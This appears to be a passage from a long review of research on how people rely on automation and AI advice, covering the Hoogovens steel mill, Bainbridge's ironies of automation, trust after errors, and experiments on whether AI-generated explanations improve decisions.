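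British Steel and Hoogovens produced a report on the mill in 1976, and *New Scientist* summarised its findings in August 1977. Michie and Johnston quote the magazine, so their account is third-hand. By their account, operators became so unsure of themselves that they sometimes left the control pulpits, the stations from which they ran the mill, unattended. They did not fully understand the control theory behind the computer's programs, and this reinforced their habit of "standing well back" unless something was very clearly going wrong. They then intervened so late that the mill produced less than plants with traditional controls.

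In a fast process, even a short delay wastes a lot of material. Suppose steel strip leaves the rollers at 10 metres a second and its thickness drifts outside the permitted range. An operator who corrects the fault after five seconds has spoiled 50 metres, while one who waits a minute to be sure has spoiled 600.

The operators also could not see the steel they were rolling, because the new design enclosed the path of the strip. Even an operator who fully understood the programs would have had to rely on instruments to find out whether they were working. Martin and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in papermaking and in many small plants, where information in a central control room is not enough because operators have to watch the machinery as well as the displays. At IJmuiden, a window or a camera might have restored some of the operators' confidence without explaining anything about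 the computer.

The consultants seem to have thought both problems mattered. They recommended putting the operators in closer touch with the process and giving them displays that would help them understand the automation's decisions, not only show the state of the mill. Michie and Johnston do not report whether Hoogovens made these changes or whether output recovered. If the company had made the strip easier to see first and changed the displays later, its production records might have shown which problem had reduced output more.

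Michie and Johnston also give no output figures. New plants often perform badly at first while engineers adjust the equipment and crews learn to use it, which may explain some of the shortfall. According to the summary, poor understanding "reinforced" the operators' habit of standing back, so they must have had some other reason for it too. The empty pulpits are still strong evidence that these operators had disengaged. The case supports the view that opacity contributed, but we can't tell from it how much.

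### From waiting to losing the skill

Hoogovens suggests how one kind of disengagement can develop. Operators who do not understand why a machine acts cannot predict what it will do next, so intervening is risky because they may interrupt a correction the machine was about to complete. They therefore wait for clear evidence of a fault, which leaves them little time to act. Because they seldom intervene, they also get little practice, which makes the next intervention riskier.

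An operator who waits may be making a reasonable decision. Suppose the automation does something odd 20 times a month and is handling the situation correctly in 19 of those cases. Each unnecessary intervention spoils one coil of steel, and failing to intervene in the one real fault spoils five. An operator who cannot tell these events apart will lose 19 coils by always intervening and only five by never intervening. Recognising the real fault would let the operator avoid any loss, and either an explanation or a clear view of the strip might help with that.

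The same caution can make people ignore a computer that only gives advice and defer to one that controls the process directly. An operator who does nothing has rejected the advice in the first case, as in Martin and colleagues' process plants, and has left the computer in charge in the second, as at Hoogovens.

Bainbridge's paper explains the later steps, in which operators act late and lose their skill. She uses "irony" to mean a set of circumstances that produces the opposite of what one would expect. Designers automate a process because they think operators are unreliable, but leave operators the tasks that nobody knows how to automate, including taking over when the automation fails. More than forty years later, in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) applied this idea to the specialists who try to help operators. They argued that the specialists' reliance on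 training, procedures, design and automation may also increase the problems it is meant to reduce.

An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots the target and then overcorrects. Bainbridge argues that physical skills fade without use, so a former expert may perform like a beginner after a long period of watching the process. If the process then responds strangely, the operator cannot easily tell whether the equipment is faulty or the last adjustment was a mistake. Yet operators usually have to take over when something is wrong, so they need to be more skilled than usual.

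Operators also need to know what has been happening. Bainbridge writes that operators who control a plant by hand may arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly has to take over from automation doesn't get this time and must act on very little information. The automation may also have hidden the problem. If a tank has a slow leak, for example, an automatic controller can keep the level normal by opening the inlet valve a little further each hour. An operator who watches only the level sees nothing unusual until the valve is fully open and the level starts to fall.

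All this can happen even to operators who understand the automation perfectly, because knowing how a controller works does not keep a person in practice at doing its job. But Bainbridge points out that opacity can make matters worse. If the computer makes decisions by a method or at a speed that people cannot follow, an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace where the disagreement begins, and can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. The operator's sense of what is acceptable is a poor test if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for these decisions.

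Bainbridge based much of her argument on general psychology and experience of industrial plants, and later research supports parts of it. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their hand-flying skills had mostly survived years of automated flight. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without the map display and recognising instrument failures. This suggests that Bainbridge was too pessimistic about some manual skills but right to worry about the thinking that manual flying requires.

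In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres where doctors had started using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced the system and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so differences in the patients or the doctors' workload may account for some of the fall. If the doctors did lose skill, opacity is an unlikely reason, because such systems draw a box around a suspicious spot on the screen and the doctor can inspect it immediately.

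### Accepting the output without question

Reliable automation gives people little reason to keep checking it. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Managers have tried to keep operators attentive by making them write down readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Martin and colleagues feared that people working with large, complex systems would lose their sense of responsibility as well as their attention, and come to feel that "the system's in charge", which would leave nobody in charge.

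Some people accept a machine's errors even when they can see evidence that it is wrong. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which the researchers had made wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience were correct about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced about 45 per cent.

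These radiologists could have seen that the supposed system was wrong without knowing how it worked, because they had the image and the training to interpret it. Experience protected them somewhat, but even the most experienced gave the wrong answer more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. They were taking part in an experiment, and might have been more careful with real patients. The wrong suggestions were also more common than they would be in a good commercial system, which should have given them more reason to be suspicious.

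### Radiologists in three departments

Radiologists at work sometimes make the opposite mistake. In a study published in 2022, Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina examined three departments of a large American hospital where radiologists used AI tools. Radiologists in one department looked for breast cancer, those in another looked for lung cancer, and those in the third estimated children's bone age, which shows how far the skeleton has matured.

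In all three departments, the AI's result often differed from the radiologist's first judgement and came without an explanation. This left the radiologists less certain, because they could not tell whether the AI had detected something they had missed or had made a mistake. Those assessing breast cancer and bone age generally did not use its results in their final judgements, but the lung specialists consistently did.

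The lung specialists' tool was opaque too. The researchers attribute the difference to "AI interrogation practices", in which radiologists worked to relate the tool's results to their own knowledge. If the tool marked a spot that a radiologist had considered harmless, for example, the radiologist could return to the scan, look for a feature that might have caused the mark, and reconsider both judgements. Because the tool gave no reasons, the radiologists constructed a possible one and could check whether it was sound, though they could not know whether it was what had actually produced the mark.

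Opacity therefore made these tools harder to engage with, but not impossible. Questioning a result takes time, and a radiologist with a long queue of patients may reasonably decide that a tool is not worth the trouble. The task may also matter, since a radiologist can examine a marked spot on a lung scan, whereas a bone age is one number based on many features of an image. But the task cannot be the whole explanation, because breast cancer software also typically marks places on the image.

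This was a field study. The researchers did not randomly assign radiologists to interrogate or ignore the tools, and they did not show that the lung specialists' diagnoses became more accurate. The radiologists who set the AI's results aside had still examined the images and made their own diagnoses, so their patients lost only what the AI could have added, which would be little if it was often wrong.

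### How trust changes after a mistake

Experiments can separate the effect of a machine's errors from the effect of its opacity more cleanly than studies of hospitals or steel mills can. In an influential experiment published in 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray had participants run a simulated plant for pasteurising orange juice, with pumps and a heater that they could control automatically or by hand. Participants' trust fell when the researchers introduced a fault, then gradually recovered. Lee and Moray described this with an equation in which present trust depends on earlier trust, the plant's performance and whether there has been a fault.

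To illustrate this gradual recovery, suppose that an operator's trust falls from 8 to 4 on a ten-point scale after a fault, and that each later run without a fault restores 40 per cent of the trust still missing. Trust rises to 5.6 after one such run, about 6.6 after two and about 7.1 after three. An operator who has just seen a fault will therefore trust the machine less than one who saw the same fault several runs ago, even if the machine is equally reliable in both cases.

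In 1994 Lee and Moray reported that participants tended to use automatic control when they trusted it more than their own ability to run the plant by hand. This may explain the behaviour at Hoogovens. Operators who distrust a program may still leave it in control if they have even less confidence in themselves. A display that improved their understanding might increase their trust in the program, but it might instead give them the confidence to take over.

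Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In several experiments, participants predicted how well students would do in a business school. They could earn money for accurate predictions and chose whether to rely on a statistical model or on a person, usually themselves. Some participants first saw the model make predictions and learned how far off each one was. They were less likely to choose the model than those who had not seen it perform, even if they had seen it do better than the person. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a human forecaster who made similar mistakes.

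The participants who saw the errors knew at least as much about how the model worked as those who did not, so opacity cannot explain the difference between them. In 2018 the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its predictions, even slightly. This gives people some control over a prediction but no better understanding of how the model produced it. Bainbridge's night shift also seems to have wanted control more than understanding.

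In experiments published in 2003, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues tested the effect of explaining why a system might make mistakes. Students used an automatic detector to help them decide whether pictures of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier. At first they considered it trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had told them why it might err. The researchers' explanation was that the detector responded to human-like shapes, which things such as a tree's shadow sometimes have.

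Students who knew that the detector could mistake shadows for soldiers trusted it more and relied on it more, even when it was not reliable enough to justify this. The explanation was true, but it gave the students no information about how often the detector made mistakes. It would apply equally to a detector that confused shadows with soldiers in one picture out of a hundred and to one that did so in thirty.

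### Opacity or visible error

These experiments suggest that people start with a fairly favourable view of a machine they cannot follow and come to distrust it when they see it fail. Other research also suggests that opacity alone often does not put people off. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people making numerical estimates gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Most of their participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, so this does not contradict Dietvorst and his colleagues' result.

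In work published in 2025, Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel found that people who knew less about AI were generally more willing to use it, because it seemed magical to them. This further weakens the case for blaming opacity, because if people distrusted whatever they did not understand, those who knew least should have been the most reluctant. The evidence is only indirect, however. A person can know a lot about AI and still be unable to follow a particular decision, and being willing to use a machine is different from being responsible for what it does.

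Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues combined 163 studies of whether people preferred AI or human decisions. They concluded that people prefer AI when they consider it more capable than a person and do not think the task requires attention to individual circumstances. For example, people favoured AI more for detecting fraud than for therapy or medical diagnosis. Neither condition is about whether people can follow the machine's reasoning.

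The best evidence that opacity itself matters concerns patients. In 2021 Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge found that people were reluctant to use medical algorithms partly because they felt they understood a human doctor's decisions better. This feeling was largely an illusion, since they also knew little about how doctors decide. People may therefore trust a machine less because it seems harder to follow than a person, even if it is not.

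In the experiments, visible errors cause distrust more directly than opacity does, but opacity affects what people conclude from an error. When a navigation program sends a driver down a closed road, the driver may lose confidence in the whole route. If the program shows that its map of that district is five years old, the driver has a reason to distrust it there and keep using it elsewhere. The radiologists had a harder problem because, when they disagreed with the tool, they often did not know whether they or the tool was wrong. An explanation was most useful to them at that stage, before anyone knew which was mistaken.

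## Experiments on whether explanations improve the use of advice

The radiologists who questioned their AI tools had to come up with their own reasons for each result, because the tools gave none. Builders of expert systems hoped to supply reasons with the advice, and language models now do so routinely. Since the 1980s, researchers have tested whether explanations help by giving some people a computer's advice alone and others the same advice with an explanation.

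### Acceptance, understanding and appropriate reliance

An explanation can raise acceptance, which is how often people take the advice. It can improve their understanding of the task or of how the system reached the advice. It can also lead to appropriate reliance, which requires telling right advice from wrong. An explanation that has one of these effects may not have the others, so an experiment's result depends heavily on what the researchers measured.

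Suppose a program gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right in 80 of them. Without explanations, its users follow 85 per cent of the right advice and override 40 per cent of the wrong advice. With explanations, they follow 90 per cent of the right advice and override 38 per cent of the wrong advice.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (out of 80) | 68 | 72 |
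| Wrong advice overridden (out of 20) | 8 | 7.6 |
| Correct decisions (out of 100) | 76 | 79.6 |
| Advice accepted (out of 100) | 80 | 84.4 |

With the explanations, users accepted more of the program's advice. Because most of the advice was right, they made more correct decisions, but they also caught slightly fewer of the program's mistakes than before. A researcher who measured only accuracy would miss this decline and report that the explanations had worked.

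An empty assurance could have improved decisions almost as much. If it had raised users' acceptance of both right and wrong advice by five percentage points, they would have followed 90 per cent of the right advice and overridden 35 per cent of the wrong advice. They would then have made 79 correct decisions, so greater compliance alone could account for 3 of the 3.6 extra correct decisions.

Even with explanations, the users did worse than the program, which was right 80 times. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) shows mathematically that a person and a program can be more accurate together than either is alone only if one corrects the other's mistakes. In the example, the users corrected 7.6 errors by overriding wrong advice and introduced 8 by overriding right advice. Right advice is four times as common as wrong advice, so a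 user who overrides 10 per cent of the right advice has to override more than 40 per cent of the wrong advice to beat the program.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Martens and colleagues used a language model to turn technical explanations of a program's predictions into short stories. People who read the stories understood the program's reasoning much better than people who saw the technical version, but the two groups agreed with its predictions about equally often.

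People may also think they understand more than they do. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) cites research in which readers of very clear explanations inferred things the explanations did not contain and were often overconfident about those inferences.

### Auditors, students and expert systems

In 1987 the psychologists Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent asked people to identify which factory was polluting a river. Participants tested for different pollutants, and a computer recommended which tests to run. A single block of explanation before the task helped little by itself. People did better when they could ask the computer "why" as each recommendation appeared. This supports the decision of MYCIN's designers to let physicians ask questions during a consultation, although the factory puzzle, unlike choosing an antibiotic, had a strategy that anyone could learn.

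*The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995) compared the three kinds of explanation that MYCIN's critics had distinguished: trace, justification and strategy. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system. Explanations made the conclusions more acceptable to them, and justifications, which Clancey had argued MYCIN lacked, changed their attitudes most.

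But Ye and Johnson measured changes in belief. An auditor who becomes more confident in a conclusion after reading a justification has improved only if the conclusion is sound. Ye and Johnson expected their findings to apply in other fields where decisions have serious consequences and are hard to verify. In those fields a persuasive justification of a wrong conclusion would also do the most harm, because users would be unlikely to discover the mistake.

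Psychologists already had a reason to expect explanations to persuade regardless of their merit. In 1977 Lee Ross and colleagues gave people a patient's case history and asked them to explain why some later event, such as a hit-and-run accident, had happened to the patient. Writing the explanation made people think the event more likely, even when they knew that the researchers did not know what had really happened. Psychologists call this the explanation effect. Laurie Swinney considered the effect in expert systems in a 1995 paper, *The explanation facility and the explanation effect*. If reading an explanation has the same effect as writing one, a user who follows a program's argument for one diagnosis will find that diagnosis easier to believe than alternatives the program has not argued for.

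Later research on forecasting software continued to treat acceptance as the goal. Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence (2006), in *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS*, gave 116 business students graphs of past data, each with a forecast and an explanation. They measured acceptance by how little the students adjusted the forecasts. Long and confidently worded explanations increased acceptance of forecasts that gave a range of values, although neither length nor a confident tone makes a forecast more likely to be right.

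Gönül and colleagues had good reason to want users to accept advice more often. In earlier experiments, students ignored good advice from a program even when they were paid for accuracy and could see that the program was outperforming them. Even an explanation that only persuaded those students to follow the advice would have improved their results.

In an experiment by Murphy, an expert system's explanations did not teach people to do the task themselves. He randomly assigned 67 accounting students to practise with an expert system that gave explanations, one that did not, or a non-automated aid. On a later test of concepts and facts, both expert-system groups did worse than the third group. The third group also did better on a decision case than the group that had been given explanations. These students probably learned more because they had to do more of the work. The groups did not differ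 significantly on another task, which tested whether they could apply what they had learned to a similar problem.

The wider research was more encouraging. Gregor and Benbasat's 1999 review, *Explanations from intelligent systems*, concluded that suitably designed explanations had improved both performance and learning. People wanted an explanation when something looked odd, when they wished to learn, or when they needed a particular fact to help solve the problem. They did not use explanations that took too much effort to obtain. Gregor and Benbasat therefore recommended displaying explanations automatically where this was not intrusive, and tying them to the case at hand.

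They also expected explanations that gave an adequate justification to produce more trust, agreement and acceptance. But a physician would want such an explanation to produce less agreement when the advice is bad.

### Machine-learning advice before 2025

In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported experiments in which people read reviews and answered questions from a law school admission test. The AI system was about as accurate as the participants. People who received its advice did better than either people or the system alone, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct.

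In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 American clinicians on case histories of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians made the correct diagnosis 73.0 per cent of the time on their own. Advice from a good AI model raised this to 75.9 per cent, and advice with an explanation raised it to 77.4 per cent. Advice from a deliberately biased model reduced it to 61.7 per cent. Accuracy was 64.0 per cent when the biased advice came with explanations, but this difference could have been due to chance.

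The explanations were heat maps, which colour the parts of a chest X-ray that most influenced the model. For the biased model, the maps highlighted areas unrelated to the disease. Most of the harm remained even though clinicians had this evidence that the model was unreliable. They may not have known how to interpret a heat map, or may have assumed that the model had detected something real in an unexpected place.

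A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, so it can give a better idea of the usual effect. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Max Schemmer and colleagues found that people made better decisions with AI advice, but that adding explanations had no detectable benefit. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. These averages include both good and bad explanations, so some kinds may still help.

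### Explanations written by language models

Language models explain their advice in fluent prose, which most people find easier to read than a heat map. Marusich and colleagues tested whether such explanations affect how people use the advice. They asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone received predictions from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some also received an explanation in neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive language, which appeared word by word to encourage them to read it.

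The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. People followed the predictions more often when they had an explanation, but the increase was statistically significant only for the neutral wording. Reliance declined with the most persuasive wording, perhaps because readers found the exaggerated language unconvincing. In a further analysis, much of the extra reliance came from cases where the prediction was wrong.

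Of the 80 people who saw only predictions, 24 were more accurate than the AI. So were 25 of those who saw neutral explanations, 18 of those who saw somewhat persuasive ones and 19 of those who saw extremely persuasive ones. These differences could easily be due to chance, and suggest at most that persuasive wording makes it harder to improve on the AI's answers.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found a gain in accuracy and examined where it came from. They asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Participants saw each car's photographs and specifications, along with a verdict from GPT-5.1, which was right for 75 per cent of these cars. Some participants also saw what the model concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. Half of each group received explanations.

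| Advice shown | Correct decisions | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 61.8% | 68% | 44% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 63.9% | 72% | 40% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 63.1% | 72% | 36% |
| Overall and separate verdicts, explained | 66.9% | 77% | 35% |

Explanations raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points when people saw only the overall verdict and by 3.8 points when they also saw the separate verdicts. Across both cases, people with explanations followed 74.6 per cent of the right advice, compared with 69.9 per cent for people without them. They overrode 37.7 per cent of the wrong advice, compared with 40.0 per cent for people without explanations. Mishra and colleagues could not distinguish this difference in overriding wrong advice from chance, but only a quarter of the decisions involved wrong advice, so they could have missed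 a small real decline.

The result closely resembles the invented example. Even the best group did worse than the model, which was right about 75 per cent of the time. Participants overrode correct advice more than twice as often as incorrect advice. The experiment had no group without AI, so it cannot show how much the advice itself helped.

The gain also depended on the model's accuracy. Between the first and last rows of the table, the share of correct advice that people followed rose by 9.6 points, and the share of wrong advice they overrode fell by 8.4 points. With three correct verdicts for every wrong one, people's accuracy rises by 0.75 × 9.6 − 0.25 × 8.4 = 5.1 points. If people had reacted in the same way to a model that was right half the time, the gain would have been 0.6 points. With a model that was right a quarter of the time, their accuracy would have fallen by 3.9 points.

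Participants accepted more advice when they could see that the photographs and the specifications led to the same verdict. This was reasonable, because agreement between two sources of evidence is usually a good sign, and participants could not have known that Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the model was equally accurate whether the two agreed or not. But when the two verdicts conflicted, participants did not become any better at overriding the model's mistakes, although a conflict is an obvious reason to look at the car again.

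### Screening ideas for a social challenge

Most of these experiments gave amateurs small tasks. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment conducted during a real competition, in which 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals. According to *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025), 72 of the evaluators were experts, the proposals addressed a global health challenge, and the advice came from GPT-4. Some evaluators worked without AI, some received a recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and some received the recommendation with a written rationale.

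Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators who saw an AI's recommendations were 19 per cent more likely to agree with them than evaluators who didn't see them, especially when the AI recommended rejection. Evaluators who also saw a rationale followed the recommendations more often, but made no better decisions than those who saw the recommendations alone.

Lane and colleagues reported in 2025 that both groups with AI outperformed the evaluators who worked alone. But Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a later version of the study in which only the unexplained recommendations improved decisions. In both versions, adding explanations did not improve decisions.

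The rationales seem to have replaced the evaluators' own reading. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) reports that evaluators who received them engaged less with the proposals and were less likely to override the AI, even when overriding it would have improved the decision. Similar disengagement has been seen at work, but here an explanation helped to cause it.

The experiment used the decisions of an independent expert panel as its benchmark, and the panel may itself have undervalued unusual ideas. The extra rejections are still worrying. Someone at the next stage can reject a weak proposal that a screener passes, but a good proposal that a screener rejects is normally never seen again, so the organisation does not find out about the mistake.

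*When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (DHInsights, 2026) reports on a *Nature Medicine* study in which primary care physicians and laypeople examined medical images. Adding explanations to the AI's recommendations appeared to do more harm than good in some situations.

### Whether more compliance is a bad thing

If a program is much more accurate than its users, they should probably accept more of its advice. De Dombal's program, for example, diagnosed abdominal pain more accurately than senior doctors did. A doctor who accepted every diagnosis it made would have helped more patients than one who trusted his own judgement, so an explanation that only persuaded doctors to accept the program's diagnoses would still have been useful.

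This argument becomes stronger as AI improves, because people who override a very accurate system will usually be wrong. GPT-4o, which Marusich and colleagues used, was right only about 67 to 76 per cent of the time on their tasks. If the model had been right 95 per cent of the time, the same explanations would probably have raised people's accuracy by leading them to follow its advice more often.

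However, users need to know whether the program is reliable enough to follow, and they can't learn this from an explanation that is equally persuasive whether the advice is right or wrong. The careful testing that the philosopher Alex John London recommends gives much better evidence.

Users who comply with the program also leave its remaining mistakes uncorrected. Campagner and colleagues analysed seven sets of clinical data and found a "dominance trap", in which a large advantage for the AI discourages people from correcting it. A hospital that keeps a physician in charge to catch errors benefits little from her review if the explanations mainly persuade her to agree.

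### How carefully people read explanations

An explanation can help people find a mistake only if they read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Some also saw an explanation of which facts about the student had influenced the suggestion. In 44.8 per cent of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

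The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation, telling readers to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who passed an ordinary attention test, 87 per cent missed it. The test was harsh because the AI had agreed with everyone's first choice in that case, so they had little reason to read further. Across the experiment, people spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. Gregor and Benbasat had similarly concluded that people want explanations when they notice something odd.

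Reading for longer did not obviously help, either. Participants were right 65.5 per cent of the time before seeing the AI's suggestion and 72.3 per cent afterwards, close to the AI's own accuracy of 73 per cent. Their final choices were right 75.1 per cent of the time when they took less than two seconds and 66.8 per cent when they took more than twenty. Difficult cases probably took longer, so this does not show that reading makes people less accurate. But quick readers lost little accuracy by following the suggestion without studying the reasons.

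Some people avoid explanations on purpose. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders and received an AI's predictions of which borrowers would default. Some explanations revealed that the AI penalised borrowers for being female or non-White, and participants who saw them were more likely to override the most profitable recommendation. When participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations. This avoidance was weaker when the explanations were purely financial or the borrowers' demographic details were hidden, so Chan interprets it as wilful ignorance.

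These explanations gave the lenders information they needed, even if they had no effect on how many loans were repaid. A lender may think it wrong to charge a woman more, even if the prediction is accurate. If the lender overrides an accurate prediction for that reason, measures of appropriate reliance that count only correct predictions would record the decision as a mistake.

An explanation that highlights gender can also arouse suspicion without improving decisions. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which people overrode recommendations 4.5 percentage points more often when the explanation highlighted gender than when it highlighted task-relevant facts, but their overrides were no more accurate. De-Arteaga, one of the researchers, concluded that the explanations made decisions neither better nor fairer.

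### Wrong explanations of right answers

A system can give the right answer for a bad reason, and researchers who score only the answer will miss any harm this does. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people to identify the architectural styles of buildings. Participants received no help, advice alone, advice with correct explanations, or correct advice with incorrect explanations. The incorrect explanations made people perform worse both while they had the AI's help and when they later did the task without it.

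Suppose an AI correctly identifies a church as Gothic but wrongly explains that Gothic churches have round arches. A reader who believes this will mistake the next Romanesque church she sees for a Gothic one. She would have been better off with the answer alone. Murphy's students learned less because the expert system did part of their work, but here people learned something false from the explanation.

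Language models make this danger more common because the same model can produce a correct answer and a mistaken argument for it. A faithful explanation, one that accurately reports the rule the model used, will still mislead a student if the rule is bad and she cannot tell. She could also learn something from a true account of pointed arches even if the model had recognised the church in some other way.

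### When explanations make answers cheaper to check

In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues at Stanford argued that people who accept wrong advice are often making a reasonable decision about effort. They gave participants mazes to solve with suggestions from an AI. In difficult mazes, where following a highlighted path takes much less work than searching for one, explanations that highlighted the AI's path reduced over-reliance. These explanations made little difference in easy mazes, since people could find the way out themselves.

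Suppose a participant earns 10 pence for each correct answer and the AI is right 80 per cent of the time. Accepting every suggestion earns her an average of 8 pence per question, and checking each one perfectly earns 10, so a check is worth 2 pence. If she values her time at a penny for every ten seconds, she should check only when it takes less than 20 seconds. She would therefore check if she could follow a highlighted path through the maze in ten seconds, but not if she had to spend a minute solving it herself.

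If the reward rises to 50 pence, a check is worth 10 pence and she should be willing to spend up to 100 seconds on it. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that higher rewards did reduce over-reliance. If the reward stays at 10 pence but the AI is right 98 per cent of the time, a check is worth only a fifth of a penny, or two seconds of her time. So users may not read even a good explanation when the system rarely fails, unless mistakes have serious consequences.

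Many explanations do not make an AI's answers easier to check. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an earlier experiment in which people could check an AI's answers about a passage by reading the passage or by examining the AI's summary and explanation. Vasconcelos noted that the two were equally hard, so it was no surprise that people accepted the answers without doing either.

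Experiments with language models support this account. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large experiment in which explanations alone increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. A reader can check whether a source supports the answer, and can notice a contradiction just by reading the explanation. *Is That Clear?* (2026) attributes matching results to Kim and colleagues, and adds that both explanations and sources made people less willing to ask follow-up questions.

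Designers can also explain only part of a suggestion and leave the user to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments, in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone received a suggested solution with no explanation, a full explanation or a partial one. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on incorrect suggestions, presumably because people had to complete the reasoning themselves. However, people tend to dislike being made to think. *Is That Clear?* notes that methods of encouraging deliberation can reduce over-reliance and still receive worse ratings from users, so a company that chose explanations by customer satisfaction might reject effective ones.

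To be useful, an explanation also has to contain something the user does not already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to detect deceptive text, and all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In the other, they judged whether a text was positive or negative, and explanations hardly helped. Anyone who reads "the food was awful" knows the reviewer disliked the meal, so highlighting "awful" adds nothing. Few people know which words are typical of a fake hotel review, so an explanation that points them out gives readers new evidence.

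In one of the more encouraging experiments, published in 2024, Benedikt Leichtmann and colleagues had visitors to an art festival use an AI system to help them decide which mushrooms were safe to eat. Visitors who received explanations made better decisions. An explanation that points out a feature of the mushroom gives people something to look for in the picture.

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, distinguishes between helping people consider the evidence for themselves and helping them understand the AI system and its reliability. The explanations in the successful experiments mostly helped people consider the evidence. People could catch a mistake because the explanation led them to a path, a source or a feature they could inspect. MYCIN's explanation in the case of J. Smith could have helped in the same way, by leading the physician back to the answer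 that needed correcting.

The choice of tasks may therefore have made explanations look less useful than they are. Many of the disappointing experiments asked for predictions or judgements that nobody could verify at the time, such as whether a student would drop out or whether a new idea would succeed. An explanation that cites a student's grades and debts cannot show that she will graduate. With mazes and spelling, by contrast, a person can confirm the answer on the spot. Medical advice often contains both kinds of claim. It takes a physician a few seconds to look up a potassium level that a program cites, but she cannot check its estimate that the patient has a 30 per cent chance of dying within a year.

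## Displays and training that let operators anticipate automation

A pilot who has to ask why an aircraft is climbing loses time, even if the explanation is good. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, therefore tried to help operators anticipate problems. They wanted displays to show what a machine is doing, what its target is and what it will do next.

### Norman's case for better feedback

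In 1985 a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine. The autopilot compensated until it reached the limit of its control, and by then the crew had no time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew regained control, and it was badly damaged.

Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, blames such events on poor feedback rather than too much automation. He compares a captain who hands control to the autopilot with one who hands it to a first officer, who flies by hand. For both captains the task is automatic, because neither is flying. The autopilot makes its corrections silently, but Norman expects a first officer making the same corrections to remark that he keeps having to correct more and more, and to wonder aloud why.

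He supports this with a fuel leak that an airline captain reported in 1987. The autopilot was hiding a growing imbalance between the wings, but the second officer noticed that fuel was falling in a tank that should not have been in use. He didn't know why, but his remark was enough for the captain to send him to look at the wing. The captain also checked the cockpit and saw that the control wheel had turned to the right.

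Norman's other case involved no automation. A commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod in 1979 after its captain became incapacitated, possibly from a heart attack. The first officer had called out that they were too low and got no reply, but this captain rarely replied to anything. Norman concludes that the lack of feedback causes the problem, whether a person or a machine is flying. The case weakens his comparison, because a human colleague can be as uninformative as an autopilot. When United Airlines had captains feign incapacity during simulated approaches, a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground.

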